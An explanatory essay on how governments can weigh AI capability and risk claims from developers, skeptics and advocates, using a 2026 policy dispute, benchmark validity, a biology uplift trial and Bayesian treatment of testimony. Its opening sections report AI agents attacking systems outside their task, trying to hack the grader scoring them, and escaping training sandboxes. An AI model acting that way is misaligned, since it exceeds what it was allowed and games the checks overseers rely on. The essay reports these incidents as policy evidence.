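# Weighing claims about AI capability and risk from interested parties

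## The decisions at stake and the people who supply the evidence

Claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, and the harm it could cause, reach governments mostly from interested parties, meaning people or organizations that gain or lose money, standing or support for a cause depending on whether others believe the claims. Three groups supply most of the claims that bear on policy: the companies that build AI systems, academics who doubt much of what the companies say, and advocates who warn of catastrophe. The problem is older than AI. Drug regulators read trials that the manufacturer paid for, and courts hear expert witnesses whom one side hired. Both consider such evidence without taking it at face value.

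### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a post on X and called for a pause in development. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI was helping to build better AI, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was that a swarm of agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) at its rival OpenAI had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe.

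OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) recount in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, a column for the news site Axios.

Washington was mostly unmoved. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could "self-police" and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, spoke of "regulatory capture", meaning that the big companies wanted rules they could afford and startups could not.

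Critics outside government had their own reasons for distrust. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain, and pointed to the coming midterm elections and to stock market listings. Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic was about to seek $100 billion from investors at a valuation of $2 trillion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Karpf (2026) accepted much of the warning and concluded from it that the industry should not police itself. The distrust extended to outside evaluators, since industry skeptics could point to financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, the organization Amodei had suggested should check the companies' work.

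On September 29 six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a one-page accord at the White House. It provides for outside evaluators and board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed and called it "a start". In the Senate, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). On November 30 the companies repeated their pleas and Sacks repeated his reply. By December 2 there was still no new law.

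### What a government has to decide

Legislators have to choose whether to license AI systems, test them, delay them, subsidize them or leave them alone, and they can put off judging who is sincere.

Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it releases a model. A September Senate draft comes close to this. It would put a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

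Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to run a program that tests advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. In a letter to congressional leaders, they wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A small federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already evaluates some companies' models.

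The main proposal for delay comes from the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with risk assessments, audits and limits on speed, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Governments can support the AI industry with cash, but also by granting permits easily and buying its products. Trump complained in September that slow permitting was driving a large Google plant to Finland, and in the same month he launched an AI-powered website for federal services. Sacks argued for leaving the industry alone in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, saying of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

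Each option makes sense only if certain things are true. Blocking a model makes sense if some models could do grave harm and officials can tell which ones. Serious doubt about whether models are safe is enough to justify a testing program. A waiting period is worthwhile if somebody would use the time to find or fix something. Subsidies make sense if the promised abilities are real and the harms manageable, and leaving the companies alone makes sense if they will catch their own mistakes or the mistakes will stay small. So the legislator needs evidence for any of these choices, including doing nothing.

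Most of the restrictive proposals target frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. The bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, for example, would make large frontier developers publish their plans for handling "catastrophic risk" and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Money is also at stake in how the frontier is defined. One measure is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks objects to a cutoff of 10²⁵ operations because, he says, leading models now take about 10²⁷. A cutoff a hundred times below that level would cover many firms that nobody considers leading.

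### Why the best evidence lies inside the companies

Outsiders can test a model once a company has released it, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare systems. But the companies' strongest models are often unreleased. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Outsiders cannot use a public benchmark to check whether those employees are right.

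Training matters as well as the finished product. Several of the incidents that alarmed Congress began when agents escaped the sandboxes, or closed environments, in which companies were training them. The company initially holds the records of what the agents did, what staff noticed and whom they told.

Some of this comes out in risk reports, in which a developer argues how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards are enough. Anthropic published one, with redactions, in August 2026. Some comes out through third-party evaluators, outside bodies that test a developer's models or check its claims. One of them, METR, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents. Amodei's plan would embed such evaluators in each frontier company with "employee-like access" so that they could examine training methods and report incidents. The rest comes from leaks and resignations.

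When outsiders need a company's consent for access, the company can influence what they learn. This is the argument for making disclosure compulsory. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that a group of senators proposed such a requirement in September, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. Better access could help either side of the argument, including a company that has a safe model but no credible way to show it. The legal publication Lawfare quotes Amodei as saying that an honest search for evidence of danger "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

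### Capability claims, risk claims and four ways to be wrong

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do. For example, Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Someone with access to the companies' code records could check this in an afternoon, though people might disagree about what counts as writing code.

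A risk claim is a statement about how likely and how severe the harm from an AI system is. For example, Amodei worried in his September essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No record would settle this claim. It combines a capability claim, that agents will soon be able to do this, with the assumptions that future agents will behave as badly as the ones at OpenAI and that nobody will have put adequate safeguards in place. Amodei gave a figure for the damage but not for the probability. "Could" covers both one chance in two and one chance in two hundred, and a government would respond to those very differently.

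Overclaiming means asserting more capability or more risk than the evidence supports, and underclaiming means asserting less. Since both errors can occur with capability and with risk, there are four kinds of error, and each has a possible example in recent history.

The ABC News report mentions a capability claim that may have been too high. AI agents at a leading company appeared to achieve a mathematical breakthrough, but accusations followed that the work was stolen from human mathematicians. If the accusation is right, the system found and reused a result, which is less impressive than discovering it. This would weaken that one announcement but would not affect AI's other mathematical results.

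The Hawley and Blumenthal letter contains an example of a capability estimate that was too low. The senators wrote that the recent break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could wreak havoc on computer infrastructure, so anyone who had those doubts had underrated the agents.

The possible case of overstated risk is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published in 2023, calling for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei now writes that the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and researchers would have learned little from them in the extra time. He is not a neutral judge, since his company was building such models, and the letter's supporters can reply that they wanted the extra time before dangerous models arrived. The letter is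 still a plausible example, but it is hard to prove after the fact that someone overstated a risk.

In a more damaging case of understated risk, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a September New York Times report described by Basu. An executive who dismisses a warning is making a claim about risk, even if he never writes it down.

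These errors matter because they affect what a government does next. Overstated risk makes a false alarm more likely, in which the government acts against a danger that does not exist, as when a regulator holds back a harmless and useful model for three months. Understated risk makes a missed danger more likely, in which the government fails to act against a real one. Errors about capability have less predictable effects. An official who believes an inflated claim may restrict a system that could never have hurt anyone, or may hand a public service to a system that cannot run it. Even talk of action can do harm. Global markets dipped on the Monday after the companies endorsed a possible slowdown.

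### Who is talking

The developers are the companies that train the models, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the most prominent in the autumn dispute. They know things that nobody else does, and they make claims of every kind in product announcements, risk reports, testimony and their executives' essays.

Skeptical academics question whether AI systems are as capable or as dangerous as others say, and many think talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that is already happening. Sarah Shoker, a fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the focus on existential risk was pushing aside issues such as the military use of AI, which already kills people.

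Safety advocates warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and press for precautions before the danger is proven. They include campaigners, researchers at nonprofits, and donors who have spent heavily on both.

People move between these groups. Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, Coxon went from developer to advocate with a single post, and Amodei runs a developer while issuing warnings an advocate might have written. The labels help sort claims but are a poor guide to any one person's views.

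The people who judge and answer these claims have interests too. AI has driven much of America's recent growth, and ABC News notes that Trump has struck deals with Silicon Valley firms that tie the economy more closely to their success. He has called AI and data centers the greatest engine of economic development in history. He stands to lose if voters decide that AI is dangerous, while some of his opponents stand to gain. Hawley and Blumenthal used the hacking incidents to press for a vote on their own bill, and Lieu was privately pitching Democratic leaders on a select committee on AI if the party retook the House.

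Investors' interests depend on what they own. Shareholders in the leading companies want high valuations, and in September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Other investors fear that a slowdown negotiated by the leading companies would preserve those companies' advantage, as the venture capitalist Bill Gurley has argued several times. Gavin Baker, another technology investor, thought Amodei was sincere and added that his proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. Both men, whose views Olson reports, may well be right, and both make their living by betting on which companies win.

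Firms that make or depend on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, also have a stake. The chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft have embraced these models, which usually cost less and which businesses can adapt with their own data. Nvidia benefits when many firms run their own models because it sells chips. Chinese startups made most of the best open-weight models, and American companies build on them. Sacks named Thinking Machines and Cursor as two that had started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). These companies have a reason to rate the danger low, since rules that restricted Chinese models would cost them money. The same rules would rid Anthropic and OpenAI of cheap competition, giving them a reason to rate it high. Microsoft is on both sides, since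 the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, said in the week of November 30 that there was "no path forward without regulation".

People who check others' claims may also have a commercial interest. Several people with Washington connections told Axios in September that they were thinking of starting their own evaluation organizations, and a law requiring outside evaluation would bring them customers.

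## When a claim goes beyond its evidence

Suppose a company tests a model on ten spreadsheets, finds no mistakes and announces that the model can do accounting. The company has overclaimed, because success on ten spreadsheets isn't enough to establish that. A critic who sees the model botch one spreadsheet and announces that AI cannot do accounting has underclaimed. Both have drawn a conclusion that their evidence doesn't support, which is a mistake even if the conclusion turns out to be true.

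In September 2025, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford guide for policymakers, cautioned against inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from success on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Little more than a year later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Faisal (2026) mentions in *ARC Prize 2026*. People who had called AI an expert mathematician because of its Olympiad results now look prescient, but their claim still went beyond the evidence they had at the time. Those who took the guide's caution to mean that AI could not do expert mathematics underestimated it.

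Most people who overclaim believe what they say, so they are not lying. A legislator can check for overclaiming by comparing a claim with its evidence, without knowing what the speaker believed.

A claim can also be false because of an honest error, without going beyond the evidence the evaluator had. For example, an evaluator might run a large, fair test but report a wrong result because reasonable checks missed a hidden fault in the grading software.

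Justified caution is easy to confuse with underclaiming. A cautious reader can say that nobody has shown the model can do something, but needs separate evidence to say that the model cannot do it. Similarly, an official can demand a safeguard because a danger is possible without claiming that it is likely.

### From a test score to a job

Salaudeen and colleagues propose checking a claim about AI in three steps. The first is to decide what kind of thing the claim is about. It may be a criterion, which somebody can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or a construct, which nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence. The second step is to state the claim in full. The third is to ask whether the evidence supports that claim, and for this they borrow five kinds of validity from the theory of educational and psychological testing:

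- Content validity: the test covers all the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity: the results agree with an established standard.
- Construct validity: the test measures the intended ability and not something else, such as skill at taking tests.
- External validity: the results hold in other settings.
- Consequential validity: the testers have considered what happens when people use and interpret the scores.

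The main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs score about 65% on it. If a model scores 90%, what can we conclude?

"The model answered 403 of these 448 questions correctly" is a record of what happened and involves almost no inference. It could still mislead if the answer key has mistakes or if the model saw the questions in training.

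The claim "The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry" is the first to require an inference, from the questions on the test to others like them. If the 448 questions were a random sample of such questions, the margin of sampling error around the 90% score would be about three percentage points. Salaudeen and colleagues think GPQA mostly supports this claim, because experts wrote the questions and the results carry over to other graduate-level tests.

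GPQA results alone do not support the claim that a model "can answer graduate-level questions across the specialized sciences." The benchmark has no medicine or engineering questions, and because it is multiple-choice, it does not show whether the model could have produced the answers without seeing them listed.

The claim "The model reasons like a graduate scientist" is about a construct, and Salaudeen and colleagues find it largely unsupported. Supporting it would require a test that covers many kinds of reasoning, a comparison with established reasoning tests, and success outside science, for instance on logical puzzles. The same goes for the claim that a model scoring 90% is better at science than experts scoring 65%.

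The Stanford guide stops short of claiming that the model can do a research chemist's job, but employers and governments care most about claims of this kind. A chemist chooses which question is worth asking, notices when an instrument gives odd readings, and keeps a project going for months, and GPQA tests none of these abilities. Testing the claim would mean giving the model the work, having judges compare its results with those of human chemists without knowing which is which, and counting the expensive mistakes. This is costly, but the question is in one way easier than the one about reasoning, because people can at least agree on whether a job has been done.

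One weakness of the framework is that it has no rule for when the evidence is enough, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their own grading of GPQA subjective. A determined skeptic can always name another untested setting. The remedy is to ask the skeptic the same questions: which model failed, at what, and why should that failure carry over to other models and tasks? Salaudeen and colleagues wrote mainly about inflated claims from developers, but their method isn't limited to those.

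### Old failures and current limits

Bowman (2021) introduced the term "underclaiming" in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, a paper for his colleagues in natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle human language. He thought researchers tired of hype had overcorrected and now described the best systems as weaker than they were.

His clearest case involves a 2017 experiment in which two researchers, Jia and Liang, altered the passages in a reading test to fool the software of the day without fooling people. The score of the best system they studied fell from 81 out of 100 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages. But papers from 2020 and later still cited the 2017 experiment, often without saying which systems had failed, and one cited it as a finding about "current deep learning systems". That citation misused a sound experiment, because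 the field had already replaced the systems that failed.

Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analyzed the weaknesses of language models. None covered a model newer than the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model with a similar design, scored 96%. Good analysis takes time, so some delay is inevitable. But someone who reads the literature straight through will compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of much older ones, and may conclude that the successes are fake.

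Researchers sometimes build a test by keeping only the questions a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero on the test however good it is, so the score doesn't measure its ability.

Bowman saw three harms in this. First, researchers waste time on problems they no longer have and lose credibility with funders and reporters. Second, they lose influence over harm that is already happening. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust a critic who says the system understands nothing, and will then ignore the same critic's accurate warning that it is biased. Third, society prepares badly for stronger systems if experts play down what current ones can do.

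One objection to Bowman's diagnosis is that academics understate what models can do for ordinary career reasons that have little to do with fighting hype. Researchers want older methods to look bad when they have a new one to offer, and they need unsolved problems to justify their projects. Many also copy citations without rereading the original. Some of Bowman's own examples fit this explanation better than his. One paper cites an argument that language models cannot learn meaning from text alone, then offers its own technique for improving them. Career motives explain less about papers that only analyze existing models, because their authors have no competing method to promote. Both accounts are probably right about some papers. If the career account is right about most of them, underclaiming should also be common in fields that nobody hypes.

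Whatever the motive, Bowman proposes a remedy that takes little effort. Anyone who reports that a model failed should say what kind of model it was, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was built to trick it. He asks less of people who report successes, because developers try to preserve successes and fix failures in the next generation of models. An old success is therefore better evidence about today's models than an old failure.

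### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, describes it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and a model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with human players. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but Faisal reports that it scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard setup.

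The gap comes from memory. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the private reasoning behind each move. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps that reasoning and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI had pressed for these memory settings in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two staff members, reports that they raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

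OpenAI gains from the higher number, but its argument is good. ChatGPT keeps its reasoning this way, so a test that discards it measures the model under conditions ordinary users never encounter. ARC Prize has a good argument too. A plain interface that is the same for everyone gives the fairest comparison between companies, and a truly general intelligence should be able to use it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

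GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its maker's memory features. Calling it the best model at these games on that basis is an overclaim, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. Calling it a general intelligence is a much bigger overclaim. ARC Prize said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

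Claims about the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, erred in both directions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that didn't mention the setup. On the standard setup it scored 62.7%. Readers who remembered GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% could easily think the score had risen by 92 points, when the like-for-like rise was 55. The Next Web then overcorrected with the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory help in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3%, so the harness cannot explain 99.9% by itself.

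Which score an official should use depends on the decision. An agency buying a model should look at the score from the setup it will run. If the agency is worried about misuse, it should look at the higher score, because criminals aren't limited to the standard harness.

### A trial with 153 novices

AI models do well on written tests about biology laboratory work, and many people fear that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in practice in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with all AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

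Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, without protocols or a teacher. The main outcome was whether they could complete three tasks that together imitate making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues registered this outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

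Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI help cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters, multiplying them by about 2.6, or anything in between.

That range is far too wide to prove safety. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants in either group succeeded that the trial could hardly detect a difference. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. They write in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. That claim is a little too strong, because the interval includes a 2.6-fold increase, which would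 be substantial.

Presenting the trial as evidence of danger would be just as wrong, though some of its results point that way. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model's assumptions) from 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes the possibilities that AI help makes no difference or lowers success. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into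 one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the study and had a seat on the advisory board that authorized publication. It had no authority over the design, and registering the outcome in advance left little room to adjust the main result afterward.

Under Bowman's rule, a citation of the trial should say that the models that made no measurable difference were those of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4. It should add that they are much weaker than the current best models and that the test was not built to trick them. A legislator who hears at the end of 2026 that "a randomized trial found that AI does not help novices make viruses" is hearing an old null result cited as a current limit. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Only a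 new trial could show whether newer models help more.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The internet group was there because the total number of successes would have meant little without it. Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do without it. A simple way to write it is:

marginal risk = number of people who try × (chance of success with AI − chance of success without it) × harm per success

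The formula leaves out the possibility that AI leads more people to try, which would add to the total. Even so, it shows how much uncertainty the trial leaves. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, the confidence interval implies that between about 1.6% and 17% succeed with AI. For every thousand people who try, that range runs from 50 fewer successes to about 110 more.

The baseline is the "without it" part, and whoever chooses it can make the same facts look alarming or trivial. For example, an advocate could truthfully say that 69% of complete beginners managed the cell-growing task with AI help, but this implicitly compares them with people who have no help at all. The gain over the internet group was 13.5 percentage points, about a fifth as large.

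A baseline that includes earlier models can also favor the developer too much. Suppose that 5% of novices can do something dangerous with the internet alone, and that five new models come out in turn, each adding three percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available. Yet after the fifth release 20% of novices can do it, four times as many as at the start, though no single release appears to have caused much of the increase.

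Baselines also go out of date. Hong and colleagues had to use firewalls to keep AI-written summaries out of their control group's search results. Few people outside a laboratory now have access to an internet without AI, so "the internet alone" no longer describes what a would-be attacker can use.

The right baseline depends on the decision. If a regulator is deciding whether to block one model, the fair comparison is with the models people could use instead, especially open-weight ones, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. A legislature deciding whether to regulate such models as a class should ask what people could do without AI, because comparing the models with each other would hide most of the risk.

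## How much an interest should count against a claim

People who choose a baseline usually have a reason for choosing it, and their opponents like to point that out. A logician would object that this proves nothing, since rejecting a claim because of who makes it is a fallacy. Sacks may be right that Anthropic wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford, but that would not change the fact that OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems. If the logician is right, legislators should ignore motives and look only at the evidence.

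### Arguments and testimony

The objection is correct about arguments, because someone who can check the premises and follow the reasoning does not need to know who is speaking. It fails for testimony, where the listener has only the speaker's word. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) is a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between experts who disagree. It describes a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and color of passing cars. The driver has some reason to believe what he hears, until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions could still be right, but he no longer has a reason to think so. A financial interest also weakens a listener's reason to believe the speaker, though usually by less than a blindfold does.

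Most of what experts tell governments is a mixture of argument and testimony. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson cannot check it and exoteric if they can. A senator can check that a company published a test result. The claim that the test measures the ability to make a virus is esoteric, and so, usually, is any claim about how strongly the result supports the company's conclusion. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, calls it extremely unpromising for laypeople to try to settle such technical questions themselves, because experts have the advantage of their training. So the senator has to take somebody's word for parts of nearly every argument, and the speaker's interest matters for those parts.

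A layperson can still learn something from a debate they only half follow. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes and the opponent rebuts none of hers, Goldman thinks this is some sign that she knows more. He puts less weight on quick, smooth answers, because a coached witness can give them without knowing much.

A speaker's interest does not matter at all when a claim has a machine-checked proof. In November 2026 OpenAI proved how many arithmetic operations it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. For n data points, the number is about n times the square root of log n in the standard linear-circuit model, as Maier (2026) describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI has a lot to gain from looking brilliant, but that doesn't affect whether a step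 passes the check. The company's interest matters only for claims that go beyond the theorem, such as how much help its model had or how much faster everyday software will become.

Few claims about AI can be assessed with almost no trust in the person making them. Accepting a benchmark score for a released model requires only a little trust, because outsiders can rerun the test. Accepting a score for an unreleased model requires more, and accepting Amodei's forecast of an internet-wide botnet mostly means taking his word for it.

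Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree, credentials and similar assessments, interests and biases, and track records. Interests are often among the easiest to discover. If one expert has a clear bias, the other has none, and the layperson has nothing else to go on, Goldman says to trust the unbiased one. In AI policy this rule seldom settles whom to trust, because developers, skeptics and advocates all have something at stake. A legislator therefore needs to know how much each interest should count against a claim.

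### How far a warning should move an official

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a warning about an AI model:

likelihood ratio = chance of a warning if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of a warning if it is safe

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a source who gains from alarm would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous, and the source would warn about 45 of them. The source would also warn about 570 of the 950 safe ones, so only 45 of the 615 warnings would be right. A warning therefore raises the chance of danger only from 5% to about 7.3%, because the source is just 1.5 times as likely to warn about a dangerous model as a safe one.

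A source that loses money by warning might warn about only 60% of dangerous models and 15% of safe ones. It misses more dangers than the first source, but its warning is stronger evidence of danger because it is four times as likely to warn about a dangerous model as about a safe one.

| Source | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Ratio | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after no warning |
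|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Loses by warning | 60% | 15% | 4 | 17.4% | 2.4% |
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% | (never happens) |

A warning from the source that always warns leaves the official's estimate at 5%, where it started. It would lower her estimate only if the source warned about safe models more often than about dangerous ones, and hardly anyone does that. Showing that someone has a motive can therefore cancel the value of their claim as evidence, but it doesn't support the opposite claim. People make this mistake when they dismiss a warning as self-serving and conclude that AI is safe, or when they conclude that a system must be dangerous because the company that calls it safe is selling it.

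As the last column shows, the chance of danger falls to 1.3% when the habitual alarmist has looked at a model and doesn't warn, which is lower than when the reluctant source doesn't warn. An advocate who says that a particular model is safe therefore deserves a careful hearing, for the same reason as a developer who says that its own model is dangerous.

Even after the stronger warning, the model is probably safe. Whether 17.4% is enough to act on depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

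### Claims that cost the speaker something

A statement against interest is a claim that would harm the person making it if people believed it. Such a claim is persuasive because people seldom knowingly make false claims that would harm them, so the chance of hearing it if it were false is low. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Slanted judgment could explain the gap, and so could companies withholding bad results or having better drugs to test. If either of the first two explanations is right, a company's rare unfavorable report deserves more weight than its favorable ones.

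A statement against interest has to actually harm the speaker's interests, which outsiders can easily misjudge. Amodei's call to slow down may harm his interests less than it appears to. His company sells the technology he wants to slow, but if investors hear the call as proof that the technology is powerful, or if the resulting law would hurt his rivals more, he might have made it anyway. Suppose these benefits raise the chance that a developer warns about a safe model from 15% to 40%, while the chance for a dangerous one stays at 60%. The likelihood ratio then drops from 4 to 1.5, and the warning is no stronger evidence than the alarmist's. The developer may still be sincere, since people can fully believe a warning that they would have found less convincing if it had been bad for business.

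The percentages here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The best way to estimate them is to look at a source's record, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a layperson can get. A layperson can judge past predictions even in a field he doesn't understand, because a claim that only experts can assess when it is made may later become one that anyone can check. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see who was right. Forecasts about AI capabilities often become checkable within a year or two. Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to score, since a disaster that hasn't happened may still be coming, or someone may have prevented it. A good record on capabilities is therefore only weak evidence of good judgment about catastrophe.

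### Sources that share a funder or a dataset

If two sources are independent, an official can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two such warnings, each with a ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 16, which raises her probability that the claim is true from 5% to about 46%. If the second source only repeats the first, her probability should stay at 17.4%, the figure after one warning.

Goldman proves this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement is just as likely whether the guru is right or wrong, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that percentage is the same when the guru is right as when he is wrong. The official should therefore ask whether a second source could have caught the first one's mistake.

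Two laboratories that analyze the same dataset are usually only partly independent. The second might notice an error in the first one's calculations, but a flaw in the data would mislead both. If the second laboratory's agreement has a ratio of 1.5 given what the first found, the two findings together have a ratio of 6 and raise the official's estimate to 24%, well short of the 46% that independent findings would give.

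A common funder causes a similar problem even if it never tells anyone what to write. Funders tend to pick researchers whose outlook they already like, so ten grantees will agree more often than ten researchers whom nobody selected. This happens whether the money comes from a company or from a donor worried about extinction. The problem can also arise without a funder. Bowman found papers repeating one 2017 experiment as a current finding, and when we weigh their agreement, they all count as one experiment.

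The chief executives who backed Amodei in September are harder to weigh. Altman could draw on his own company's records of the attack, which would make him partly independent, but he agreed within hours of reading or hearing about a rival's essay. His agreement adds some evidence, but less than a fully independent witness would.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can add evidence by choosing well whom to follow. If people who know a field defer to one researcher and ignore another, their deference is evidence about the two researchers, even if none of them has checked the latest result. Their agreement is then more likely if the researcher they follow is right than if that researcher is wrong. A large following is therefore worth something when the followers are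 good judges of researchers, but this doesn't justify a head count of people whom one donor chose.

### What cheap talk can convey

So far a source has either warned or not warned. Real speakers also choose their words, and an interested one will choose words that move the listener toward the conclusion he wants. Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the standard analysis, found that a biased speaker can still convey some information, but only roughly.

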